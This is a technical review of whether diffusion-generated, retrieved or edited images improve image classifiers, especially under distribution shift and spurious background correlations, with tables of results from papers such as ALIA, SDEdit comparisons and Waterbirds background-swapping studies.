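*Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation* (Burg, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with classifiers trained from scratch. The team doubled a random tenth of ImageNet, about 127,000 photographs, with images from different sources and trained a ResNet-50 on each combination. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, either with varied prompts or after fine-tuning on the ImageNet photographs. The retrieved images came from LAION-5B, the larger collection from which Stable Diffusion's training data was drawn, and were those closest to each class name. The team repeated the main comparisons on all of ImageNet and on Caltech256, a smaller set of object photographs.

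The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Added images | A tenth of ImageNet | All of ImageNet | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.1 | 59.3 |
| Generated with varied prompts | 60.9 | 78.7 | 68.2 |
| Generated after fine-tuning | 61.2 | 78.8 | 68.1 |
| Retrieved | 62.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| More ImageNet photographs | 70.2 | – | – |

Retrieval clearly outperformed generation when real photographs were scarce. On all of ImageNet and on Caltech256, the differences between retrieved and generated images were about as small as the measurement error, so those results are better read as a tie. Burg and colleagues estimate that retrieval was also 30 times faster than generating images from prompts, and it didn't need a GPU. On the 10% subset of ImageNet, they would have needed four to five times as many generated images to match the benefit of the retrieved ones.

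Duplicates cannot explain the lead, because only 11 of the nearly 127,000 test images were in the retrieved data for the smaller experiment.

In the bottom row of the table, adding more ImageNet photographs gave 70.2%, 7.6 points better than adding retrieved images. Web images differ from ImageNet's in style, and the search makes mistakes with words like "papillon", which is a breed of dog but also the French word for butterfly. Retrieval beat generation in this experiment, but it was a poor substitute for collecting real images from the test conditions.

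### Conditions the generator has already seen

Geng et al. and Burg et al. compared retrieval and generation on ordinary test images, not under distribution shift. Both teams left robustness to future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about unseen conditions.

Results that favour generated images under distribution shift usually lack a retrieval baseline. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025), for example, reports that classifiers trained on generated images outperformed those trained on real images by up to 15% on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

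Critics can object that such benchmarks are unseen by the classifier but not by the generator, which was trained on many sketches from the web. The comparison is then between a model with access to sketches and one without, and it would be surprising if access didn't help.

Earlier results fit this explanation. Bansal and Grover found no improvement on sketches when their generator was trained only on ImageNet. On DomainNet, the gains were smallest for quick drawings, a style that Stable Diffusion can hardly produce. The upstream data may also contain some of the test images. Burg and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% of ImageNet's images are in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B.

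How much this matters depends on the developer's aim. Someone who only needs a classifier for sketches has no reason to care whether the generator was trained on sketches, although real sketches from the web might work better. The objection is more serious when researchers use a gain on ImageNet-Sketch to predict what will happen with a new scanner or an unusual camera. If the web has few images from such a device, the generator will have learned little about them that could help the classifier. A stricter test would use conditions that first appeared after the generator's training data was collected, and would compare generated images with retrieved ones.

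### Where retrieval fails

Retrieval requires access to the upstream data, which Geng and colleagues concede developers often don't have. A company may keep its training images secret, or privacy rules may forbid sharing them. Even a public collection can be too large to download. In these cases, the generator may be the only way to benefit from the data.

Some subjects are also scarce on the web. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment with medical images in which a generator adapted to real scans produced better training data than a search of LAION.

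Generation is most promising for combinations that the upstream data do not contain. LAION may have thousands of fire engines and thousands of sandstorms but no fire engine in a sandstorm. A search would find nothing suitable, while a generator might combine what it has learned about each. Such an image would not violate the data processing inequality, because everything in it comes from the upstream data and the prompt. It could still make that information easier for a classifier to use, by showing that a fire engine keeps its label when brown dust hides most of its colour.

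Geng and colleagues recommend generating such missing combinations as a next step, and Burg and colleagues also see this as a possible advantage over retrieval. Neither team tested the idea. The generator might not depict these combinations correctly, since in the aircraft results Stable Diffusion often got the engines wrong on planes in its training data.

### Generating from the developer's own images

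When a developer uses Stable Diffusion to make training images, any improvement could come from the images Stable Diffusion was trained on or from generating new ones. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, isolated the effect of generation by training each generator only on the classifier's own training set. They compared four generators and four classifier networks, all trained from scratch, on six datasets of small images, two of them medical.

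In this setting, the generated images give the classifier no information about the target conditions that is not already in the training set. Apart from the training set, only the generator's design shapes these images, through its built-in assumptions about what images are like.

Kua and Song's results for CIFAR-100 allow a direct comparison between generated images and additional real ones. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers that began with 40% of the real training photographs. The generated images come from a diffusion model trained on the same 40%. Traditional augmentation means cropping, flipping and otherwise altering the real photographs. The classifiers in the last three columns were trained on the same number of images for the same number of steps.

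| Classifier | 40% real | 40% real, plus traditional augmentation | 40% real, plus generated | 80% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 74.2 |
| ViT | 46.2 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 55.9 |
| Swin-T | 41.2 | 45.0 | 49.2 | 54.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.8 |

Generated images helped three of the four classifiers by 3 to 8 points. Since no outside images were involved, this supports the point that processing can make existing information easier to learn. But doubling the real photographs worked better in every case, and ResNet-18, the most accurate classifier, gained nothing from the generated images.

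More generated images sometimes brought much larger gains. With the full training set and eight generated images for each real one, ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.9% to 66.4%. However, the classifier also trained for about nine times as many steps. Kua and Song report that traditional augmentation achieves most of the largest gains when the classifier trains for the same number of steps.

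Generated images could also reduce accuracy. On a set of skin images, adding eight images from one of the diffusion models for every real image lowered the ViT's accuracy from 77.6% to 72.6%, while the same amount of traditional augmentation raised it to 78.4%.

To explain these mixed results, Kua and Song derive an upper bound on a classifier's excess error, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible classifier of its kind. Let n be the number of real images, α the number of generated images per real image, and d the total variation distance between real and generated images. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Two of the terms in the bound pull in opposite directions:

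- The cost of training on imperfect images is proportional to 2α/(1 + α) · d, which grows as the developer adds more of them.
- The error from having a limited sample is proportional to 1/√((1 + α)n), which shrinks as the training set grows.

Generated images are therefore most likely to help when they closely resemble real ones and real ones are scarce. The bound is too loose to predict how large a gain will be, but it also implies that a classifier close to the best of its kind has little room to improve. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this.

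Kua and Song tested their classifiers only in familiar conditions. In unfamiliar ones, a generator without outside data would be at a serious disadvantage.

No published result from 2025 or 2026 seems to show generated images beating images retrieved from the generator's own upstream data in a like-for-like test. The nearest is *SynGallery* (2026), which is about recognizing individual paintings. It places catalogue photographs of real paintings in a synthetic gallery and renders them from several viewpoints. A model trained on 12,403 renders scored 73.5 on a measure of precision, compared with 67.2 for one trained on the same number of original photographs.

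The renders add information about how a painting looks on a gallery wall, which gives them an advantage over the photographs they were made from, though they contain nothing new about the paintings themselves. The comparison doesn't show that renders are better than retrieved images, because it left out visitors' own pictures of the same paintings, which a web search might have found.

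## The case for editing real images instead of generating whole ones

Geng and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often draws aircraft with the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. A developer who already has a correctly labelled photograph of an Airbus A320 needs a generator only to show it in snow. Supporters of the third view therefore keep the photograph and use the generator to change one condition at a time. The labelled object comes from the photograph, so the generator has fewer chances to introduce errors.

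*Not Just Pretty Pictures* (Yuan, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) treats an image as a function g(y, c) of its label y and environmental conditions c, such as the weather or the background. An ideal edit changes the image to g(y, c′), so the conditions differ but the label remains correct. Ordinary augmentation does this in simple ways. For example, rotating a photograph imitates a change of viewpoint, though rotation can also make a label wrong by turning a 6 into a 9. But no simple formula adds realistic snow to a photograph or turns a cartoon into a photograph.

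Editing can also combine information from the photograph and the generator. The photograph shows what a rare class looks like, which the generator may never have learned, and the generator adds the snow, which the developer has never photographed. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-based Augmentation*, therefore prefer editing to pure generation for specialized tasks.

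### How an edit works

SDEdit, the simplest method, adds some noise to the photograph and then denoises it, so the result depends on the strength setting, which controls the amount of noise. Suppose the photograph shows an A320 on a sunny runway and the prompt is "an Airbus A320 in heavy snow". The mixtures below follow from the noising formula and Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule. The last column is illustrative and was not measured.

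| Strength | Starting mixture | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 × photograph + 0.64 × noise | The same aircraft and runway in duller light, with little or no snow |
| 0.6 | 0.40 × photograph + 0.92 × noise | A snowy runway with the same layout, but new windows, markings and engines |
| 0.9 | 0.12 × photograph + 0.99 × noise | A new snow scene with an aircraft in roughly the same place |

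At an SDEdit strength of 0.9, the generator redraws the aircraft, so the label is about as unreliable as for an image made from text alone. SDEdit is useful only if some lower strength changes the condition but preserves the details that define the class. Such a strength should be easy to find for photos of dogs, but it is much harder to find for photos of an A320, which differs from the A321 mainly in length.

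Other editors try to avoid this trade-off. InstructPix2Pix follows written instructions such as "make it snow". It is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on examples that each contain an original image, an instruction and the edited result. ControlNet adds a second network that makes the generator follow a map of the photograph's edges, so the outline of the aircraft stays in place while its surface and surroundings change.

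Inpainting protects the object most strictly. The developer covers part of the photograph with a mask, and the generator redraws only that part. In *Does Feasibility Matter?*, Liu, Bader and Kim (2025) automated the process for backgrounds. One model finds the object, another traces its outline, and an inpainting model redraws everything else almost completely, at strengths between 0.9 and 0.99. The program then pastes the object's original pixels back in, so the object itself doesn't change. However, fog and darkness affect the object as well as its surroundings, and an aircraft pasted from a sunny photograph into a night scene would still look sunlit.

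All these methods work best when the generator can produce images of a class from its name, which it may not be able to do if the class is rare. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (Trabucco, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called DA-Fusion, which adds a new token, in effect an invented word, to the generator's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent this token, until a prompt containing it produces images like the few labelled examples of the class. DA-Fusion then edits the real photographs by partial noising, with the new token in the prompt.

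Trabucco and colleagues report that this improved accuracy on several few-shot tasks, including recognizing a weed. They also considered the objection that a generator may already have seen the test classes. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), they tried two ways to prevent such leakage, one acting on the model and one on the data.

### ALIA and its correction

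With any of these editors, someone has to decide which conditions to add. Dunlap and colleagues automated this choice in ALIA, short for Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation. It has five steps:

1. A captioning model, BLIP, describes each training photograph.
2. A language model, GPT-4, summarizes a sample of the captions into fewer than ten settings and leaves out anything about the class. One such setting for birds is "on rocks".
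3. An image editor changes the training photographs to fit these settings.
4. CLIP removes obvious failures, such as an edit that no longer shows a bird.
5. A classifier trained on the original photographs removes subtler failures. If it confidently gives an edit the original label, the edit has probably changed too little. If it confidently gives another label, the edit has probably damaged the object.

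A new classifier then learns from the original photographs and the remaining edits.

*Semantic-Guided Generative Image Augmentation Method with Diffusion Models for Image Classification* (2023) reports that BLIP's captions can do harm on fine-grained classes such as car models, because BLIP struggles to describe them in enough detail. Leaving the class out of the summary avoids this problem.

The last filter is more questionable. A classifier trained without images of snow may label a fox in snow as a wolf with high confidence, and the filter would then discard a correct image of the kind the developer needs. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) describes a looser test, which keeps an edit if its true label is among the classifier's top few predictions.

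ALIA's access to the target conditions depends on which photographs it captions. If they come from the training set, GPT-4 can list only settings that already occur there. ALIA can then show a bird on rocks when the training set had rocks only behind other birds, but it cannot suggest a sandstorm if no training photograph shows one. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) instead describes captioning example images from the test distribution, which the developer would need to have. It also points out that ALIA never revises its prompts based on the images they produce, and reports better results with a method that does.

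ALIA's results require careful interpretation because Dunlap and colleagues had to correct them after a reader found a bug in how their code saved and reloaded trained networks. When they reran the experiments, ordinary augmentation beat ALIA on CUB, a dataset of bird species, according to a notice in their code repository. They also replaced a test on aircraft with one on Waterbirds.

In the October 2023 revision of their paper, Dunlap and colleagues report that ALIA outperformed both ordinary augmentation and images generated from text by up to 7%. On iWildCam, the wildlife dataset that uses different cameras for training and testing, ALIA's edits even did better than additional real photographs. That comparison used a subset of about 6,000 training photographs and added about 2,200 images.

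The CUB result remains unclear. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era*, which describes the version with Waterbirds, says that ALIA beats existing augmentation even without a change of domain. This is hard to reconcile with the repository's notice, so CUB is best left out of the case for editing. The iWildCam result is more relevant to unseen conditions, and it is one of the few results in which altered images beat real ones.

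### Editing compared with generation and retrieval

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues ran a broader test of editing, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained a ResNet-50 on images from a single domain and edited versions of those images, then tested it on the dataset's other domains. They repeated this with each domain as the training set.

The experiments used four datasets: PACS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home shows everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. NICO++ sorts its images by context (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water).

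The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Every method that involved a generator or a search used the same short prompts, such as "a sketch of an elephant", except InstructPix2Pix, which takes instructions.

| Added images | PACS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Best earlier augmentation method | 68.9 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| Edited with InstructPix2Pix | 66.8 | 62.3 | 70.3 | 27.7 |
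| Edited with ControlNet | 74.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 30.0 |
| Edited with SDEdit | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 |
| Generated from text | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 |
| Retrieved | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 |

SDEdit beat the best of ten earlier augmentation methods on every dataset. Learning a new token, as DA-Fusion does, raised accuracy on PACS only slightly above SDEdit's, to 77.3%. SDEdit also helped a much larger network, ConvNeXt-L, raising its accuracy on PACS from 69.4% to 84.8%. But generating whole images from text worked better than SDEdit on all four datasets, which weakens the case for editing real images.

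Yuan and colleagues suggest that the starting image can limit the generator, and their results for individual domains support this. When the training images were DomainNet's quick drawings, SDEdit reached 15.9% and generation from text reached 48.4%. A few pen strokes give an editor little to turn into a photograph. The quick drawings account for about three-fifths of the gap between the two methods on DomainNet.

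Most developers preparing for bad weather start with photographs and want the new images to look like photographs too. Of the four datasets, NICO++ is the closest to their situation, and the gap there was only 0.4 points. SDEdit reached 73.7%, the highest result on NICO++, with more detailed prompts written by a language model. Yuan and colleagues did not try those prompts with text-to-image generation on NICO++, so the result doesn't show that editing is better.

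The four datasets also consist mostly of common objects, which Stable Diffusion draws well. A real photograph should matter most for classes that the generator gets wrong, such as particular aircraft, and this comparison did not include such classes. A better generator might not solve that problem. Li, Shi and colleagues found in 2026 that an editing method became less useful for bird species when they moved it to Stable Diffusion 3.5.

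The retrieved images came from Stable Diffusion's training data, so this is one of the few tests of retrieval under distribution shift. Retrieval was best on Office-Home and nearly matched generation on PACS, but it trailed generation on NICO++ and DomainNet, by almost 10 points on the latter. So the advantage Geng and colleagues measured for retrieval on ordinary test images doesn't always hold on unfamiliar ones. Yuan and colleagues add that a search needs more than 200 terabytes of storage, while the generator takes about eight gigabytes.

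They also checked whether the developer has to name the target condition. For each test domain in PACS, they edited images into every style except the one being tested. Average accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 76.4% when they included that style. They conclude that a precise description of the target is unnecessary.

The results behind this average vary widely, though. With photographs as the training set, leaving out the test style lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 57.5%, slightly below the best earlier augmentation method at 58.4%. For a developer who has only photographs, describing the target therefore added about five points. With sketches as the training set, leaving out the test style raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.6%.

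Editing was less useful against image corruption. Yuan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images with added blur, noise and compression. SDEdit helped, but ordinary augmentation helped more. Developers can produce these corruptions with simple image processing.

### Guidance by text or by image

A developer with real images from several conditions can edit images from each condition to look more like the others. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) edited every training image towards each training domain, including its own. With three training domains, this made the dataset four times as large. They then tested the classifier on a domain left out of training.

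They used text guidance and image guidance. Text guidance names the class and the style, as in "a cat in painting style". Some differences are hard to put into words, such as the difference between two hospitals' scans. For these, image guidance gives a modified version of Stable Diffusion two images of the same class from different domains, and the model mixes them.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The team used image guidance for VLCS, which combines photographs from four existing collections, and text guidance for the rest. The second row shows the best competing training algorithm in the main comparison.

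| Training | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 85.5 | 66.5 | 40.9 | 77.5 |
| Best competing algorithm | 86.3 | 68.7 | 42.7 | 78.8 |
| With edits towards other training domains | 88.5 | 68.2 | 43.1 | 78.9 |
| With edits towards the target as well | 89.5 | 70.8 | 44.8 | – |

Hemati and colleagues' own figures do not support their claim to the best results on every dataset. Without a description of the target, their method was slightly behind on Office-Home and effectively tied on VLCS. On VLCS it also fell behind three other methods when the team used a different procedure to choose the final model. The DomainNet figures come from a single run because the method had produced more than four million images, too many to train on repeatedly.

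Describing the target added 1.0 to 2.6 points, so a few words about the deployment conditions helped even a developer who had several real domains. The other gains may depend less on new conditions than the method's name suggests. On PACS, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 88.5%, but generated variations that stayed within each image's own domain reached up to 87.5%, or up to two-thirds of that gain. On Office-Home, making extra images for the rarer classes raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.9%. Some of the benefit evidently comes from having more images and more even class sizes.

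### Whether an edit has to be realistic

ALIA takes its settings from real captions partly to keep its edits plausible. To test whether plausibility matters, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for feasible and infeasible backgrounds, colours and textures. For example, a Yorkshire terrier by a lake is feasible, while one on an oil rig is not. A "neon pink" Audi counts as infeasible because Audi never sold that model in that colour.

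The team made five edits of each training photograph in three datasets, covering pet breeds, aircraft models and car models. For colours and textures, they combined inpainting with ControlNet to preserve the object's shape. They then fine-tuned CLIP for the same number of steps in every experiment. Fine-tuning on the real photographs alone gave an average accuracy of 90.8%, and the other averages were as follows:

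| Edited attribute | Edits only, feasible | Edits only, infeasible | Real photographs and feasible edits | Real photographs and infeasible edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 92.0 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Colour | 89.0 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| Texture | 88.8 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 |

Feasibility made almost no difference when the training data included the real photographs. The choice of attribute mattered more. New backgrounds improved accuracy by about 1.6 points, while new colours and textures had little effect or slightly reduced it. Liu and colleagues suggest that changes to the object disturb the features that define its class. A cat's colour can help to identify its breed.

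The background edits did better even without the original photographs in the training set. Every edit still contained the real object, so this result supports the idea of taking the labeled object from a real photograph. Most of the gain came from aircraft, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to about 88%. Pet breeds improved by only 0.1 percentage points, from an already high 95.2%.

Resemblance to real photographs poorly predicted how useful the images were for training. The aircraft images with new backgrounds were further from the real ones, as measured by FID, than those with new colours or textures, yet they made better training data.

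Except for Waterbirds, these tests used the datasets' ordinary test images, so they provide little evidence about unseen conditions. On Waterbirds, background edits also helped, and infeasible edits helped slightly more than feasible ones. A developer who wants a classifier to ignore the background may therefore not need to know which backgrounds will appear in deployment.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of edits per real photograph from one to five on the aircraft dataset. Background edits improved on the real-data baseline at every ratio. Colour and texture edits did slightly better than the baseline at low ratios, but accuracy declined as the team added more.

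## Can generated counterfactuals break reliance on backgrounds?

In Liu and colleagues' tests, new backgrounds helped more than new colours or textures, and they also helped on Waterbirds. The makers of that dataset cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, mostly matching each bird to its usual habitat. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give these counts for the training set:

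| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" whenever the picture contains water and "landbird" otherwise. It would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Networks also tend to learn simple features first, and water is simpler than the shape of a beak. The 56 waterbirds on land do little to discourage this rule, since they make up only 1.2% of the data and a large network can memorize them one by one. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary network's accuracy on its worst group was 99.9% for training images but only 65.0% for test images. Half of each kind of bird in the test set appears on water and half on land, so the water rule would score 50% there overall and 0% on mismatched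 birds.

Swapping backgrounds removes the clue. In the original data, the share of waterbirds depends heavily on the background:

P(waterbird | water) = 1,057 / 1,241 = 85%

P(waterbird | land) = 56 / 3,554 = 1.6%

If the developer replaces every image with two, one showing the bird on land and one showing it on water, each background has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds. The probability that the bird is a waterbird is then 23% on either background. The background no longer predicts the label, so the classifier can reduce its error only by using the bird. If the developer keeps the original images as well, the probability is 36% on water and 14% on land, so part of the correlation remains.

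Recent large models have the same weakness. Roder and Schweighofer asked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to classify the birds and ignore the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6%.

### From shuffled pixels to FLUX Fill

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses boxes or outlines around objects to make two kinds of altered image. One kind keeps the object and replaces the background. The other removes the object and fills the hole to match the surroundings. On these images, training penalizes the classifier for still predicting the original class. The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives that class. It is near zero for small p and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

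The experiments used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 47.5% when each object appeared on a background from another class. Training on images in which a GAN had painted over the object raised accuracy on these mismatched images to 50.0%. Keeping the object and shuffling the pixels of its background helped more, raising accuracy to 53.3%, even though the resulting images look nothing like real scenes. Using both methods raised it to 54.2%.

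Later methods use diffusion models. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) presents Diffusion Driven Balancing, which keeps the background and repaints the bird. The method first learns a new token for each class from a few dozen examples, as DA-Fusion does. For example, a segmentation model then outlines a landbird in a forest, and Stable Diffusion paints a waterbird in its place. This produces the rare combination directly, but it loses the main advantage of editing because the labelled object now comes from the generator.

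The method filters out bad images with a classifier trained on the original data. It deletes an image if the classifier still gives the old class a high probability, or if the repainted area contributes too little to the new class's score. On Waterbirds, it deleted 924 of 2,412 images. Since the classifier relies on backgrounds, the filter may also delete a correctly painted waterbird because the trees behind it keep the landbird probability high.

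Sadiku and colleagues edit existing images rather than generate new scenes. Their program makes small changes to an image's pixels until an already trained classifier assigns it a randomly chosen label, and an extra term keeps the result close to typical images with that label. A new classifier then learns from the altered images and the chosen labels, even when a person would call those labels wrong. Because the labels are random, the visible background no longer predicts them.

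Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, keep the bird and generate the background. FLUX.1 Fill, a newer inpainting model, paints four scenes around each bird, two of water and two of land. The network first learns to give the same bird similar features in different scenes, much as MixDiff pairs a photograph with a generated variation. It then learns to classify birds with Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group:

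min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for its average loss on group g, such as waterbirds on land. Group DRO needs group labels, which record both the bird and the background for every training image.

The table compares each method with ordinary training in the same paper. All figures are in per cent. Papers average over the groups differently, so average accuracies are comparable only within a row.

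| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, method | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible counterfactuals | None | 65.0 | 76.1 | 87.6 | 86.5 |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | Validation images only | 74.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| FLUX Fill with paired training | Training and validation images | 70.8 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 95.4 |

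Generated counterfactuals clearly reduce reliance on backgrounds here, though the two highest scores look less reliable. Diffusion Driven Balancing reached 93.0% when it learned its tokens from 30 images, but only about 90% with 10, 20 or 40. Yadav and colleagues list the method at 88.4%.

The paper's own method fell from 92.5% to 89.6% without the paired training. In the same comparison, Group DRO reached 91.6% without any generated images. The training recipes may differ in other ways, but these figures are no evidence that adding generated backgrounds alone improves on Group DRO.

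### Stronger edits on a biased set of aircraft

Waterbirds has 240 training images that break the correlation. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* reports a harder test on aircraft photographs that Dunlap and colleagues compiled. In the 400 training photographs, every Airbus on the ground is on a road and every Boeing on the ground is on grass, although both also appear against the sky.

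The paper's method, SaSPA, extracts the edges of a real aircraft and uses ControlNet to generate a new image from those edges and a GPT-4 prompt. It keeps the outline of the aircraft but none of the original pixels, so it can change the scene more than SDEdit can at a safe strength. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the mildest edits first.

| Added images | Familiar combinations | Unfamiliar combinations | All test images |
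|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary augmentation) | 88.2 | 10.2 | 71.0 |
| Real Guidance | 86.9 | 17.7 | 71.7 |
| ALIA | 84.9 | 25.1 | 71.8 |
| SaSPA | 81.9 | 41.5 | 73.0 |

Stronger edits raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations and lowered it on familiar ones. Some of the loss is expected, because the background indicates the answer in familiar combinations, and a classifier that uses it less loses that help. Errors in the generated aircraft may account for the rest.

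SaSPA raised accuracy by 31.3 points on unfamiliar combinations and lowered it by 6.3 points on familiar ones, so it improves overall accuracy if unfamiliar combinations make up more than about one image in six in use. But even with SaSPA, the classifier scored below 50% on unfamiliar combinations, which is worse than guessing between the two classes and suggests that the background still misled it.

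### Reweighting and pasting

Before running a diffusion model, developers can try methods that need less compute and no generated images. If they know the background of each image, they can use Group DRO or deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on data with equal numbers from each group.

They can also paste objects onto other real backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer automated this with a method called AutoBackSwap:

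1. A person marks roughly where the bird is in 287 images, which took a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these marks to separate bird from background in the rest of the training set.
3. An inpainting GAN fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background.
4. During training, the program pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, changing their size, position and angle.

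Training does not need group labels. The program picks a class at random and takes a background from one of that class's images, which gives a fairly even mix of land and water because these backgrounds are so closely tied to the classes. However, Roder and Schweighofer tuned their settings using worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels for those images.

They trained each method twice, once on the full dataset and once without the 240 mismatched birds. Results are in per cent:

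| Method | Worst-group accuracy, full data | Average accuracy, full data | Worst-group accuracy, no mismatched birds | Average accuracy, no mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

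Reweighting fails when the training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds, because it has no such examples to give more weight to. AutoBackSwap performs almost as well without them, since it can make images of waterbirds on land by combining birds and backgrounds that never appeared together.

Group DRO's 82.2% is well below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list. Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which probably disadvantaged a method designed to improve accuracy on the worst group. When the training data includes a few mismatched images and good group labels, reweighting may come within a point or two of the best generative methods.

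On Waterbirds, then, pasting works as well as generating new scenes. Filling the holes in AutoBackSwap with the background's average colour, instead of using a GAN, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. This fits Chang and colleagues' results with shuffled pixels. Making the background uninformative seems to be enough to stop a classifier from using it, whether or not the scene is realistic.

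### When the generator shares the correlation

Generators also learn from photographs in which objects appear in their usual surroundings, so a prompt for a duck will probably produce water as well, and a prompt for a crow will probably produce land. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 generated waterbirds to the Waterbirds dataset without specifying a background, and 950 of them appear on water. The share of waterbirds on land would stay at 5.0% (56 of 1,113 before and 106 of 2,113 after), and a classifier trained on the larger dataset would still learn to rely on the background.

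The better-documented cases concern people. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) describes findings that text-to-image models tend to associate professions with one gender. It also cites evidence that diffusion models can produce more white faces than dark-skinned ones even after training on balanced data.

The obvious remedy is to name the background in the prompt. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, using NICO, a set of natural photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. They generated 229,000 images, enough to give every combination of object and context equal weight. Worst-group accuracy was 33.5%, lower than the 35.0% from ordinary training.

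The images looked plausible, so the generator had not obviously failed to follow its prompts. Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary text-to-image output differs too much from the original photographs. Their method, DecoupleGen, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on each photograph to learn separate tokens for the object and its context, then keeps the object's token and changes the context. With the same number of images, it raised worst-group accuracy to 49.2% and average accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. An earlier method that guides the generator with feedback from a classifier also reached 49.2% worst-group accuracy.

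Background inpainting makes the correlation easier to avoid because the developer can assign scenes without regard to class. Some of the old background can remain around the object, such as a strip of water at a duck's feet. AutoBackSwap reduces this risk by cutting out the bird with a tighter mask than the one it uses to clear the background.

Inpainting also has trouble with objects that depend on their surroundings. Liang and colleagues show an example in which removing a skier leaves the skis floating. Without a person, the skis would have to be somewhere else to look believable, but a method that preserves every pixel of the skis cannot move them.

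### Tests on ordinary photographs

Waterbirds favors AutoBackSwap because the method makes its training images in much the same way as the dataset's creators made the test images. A classifier may learn, for example, to recognize a pasted bird by its sharp outline, which a real bird standing in grass doesn't have. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem on ImageNet-9 by leaving out their own version of background pasting, which would have had an unfair advantage because the test images had been made the same way. Roder and Schweighofer's other two test sets consist of images from text-to-image models, so results on them don't show how well the method works on real photographs.

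Yadav and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. In their MetaShift test, the training photographs show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test photographs show both animals with shelves. In their NICO++ test, the network learns to tell foxes from wolves in four contexts and is then tested in autumn scenes and dim light. The prompts for FLUX Fill mention neither condition. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

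| Method | MetaShift | NICO++ (foxes and wolves) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3 ± 3.4 | 74.9 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 67.1 ± 3.5 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
| DFR | 72.8 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 3.9 |
| Recombined parts of real images | 78.3 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 3.2 |
| FLUX Fill with paired training | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

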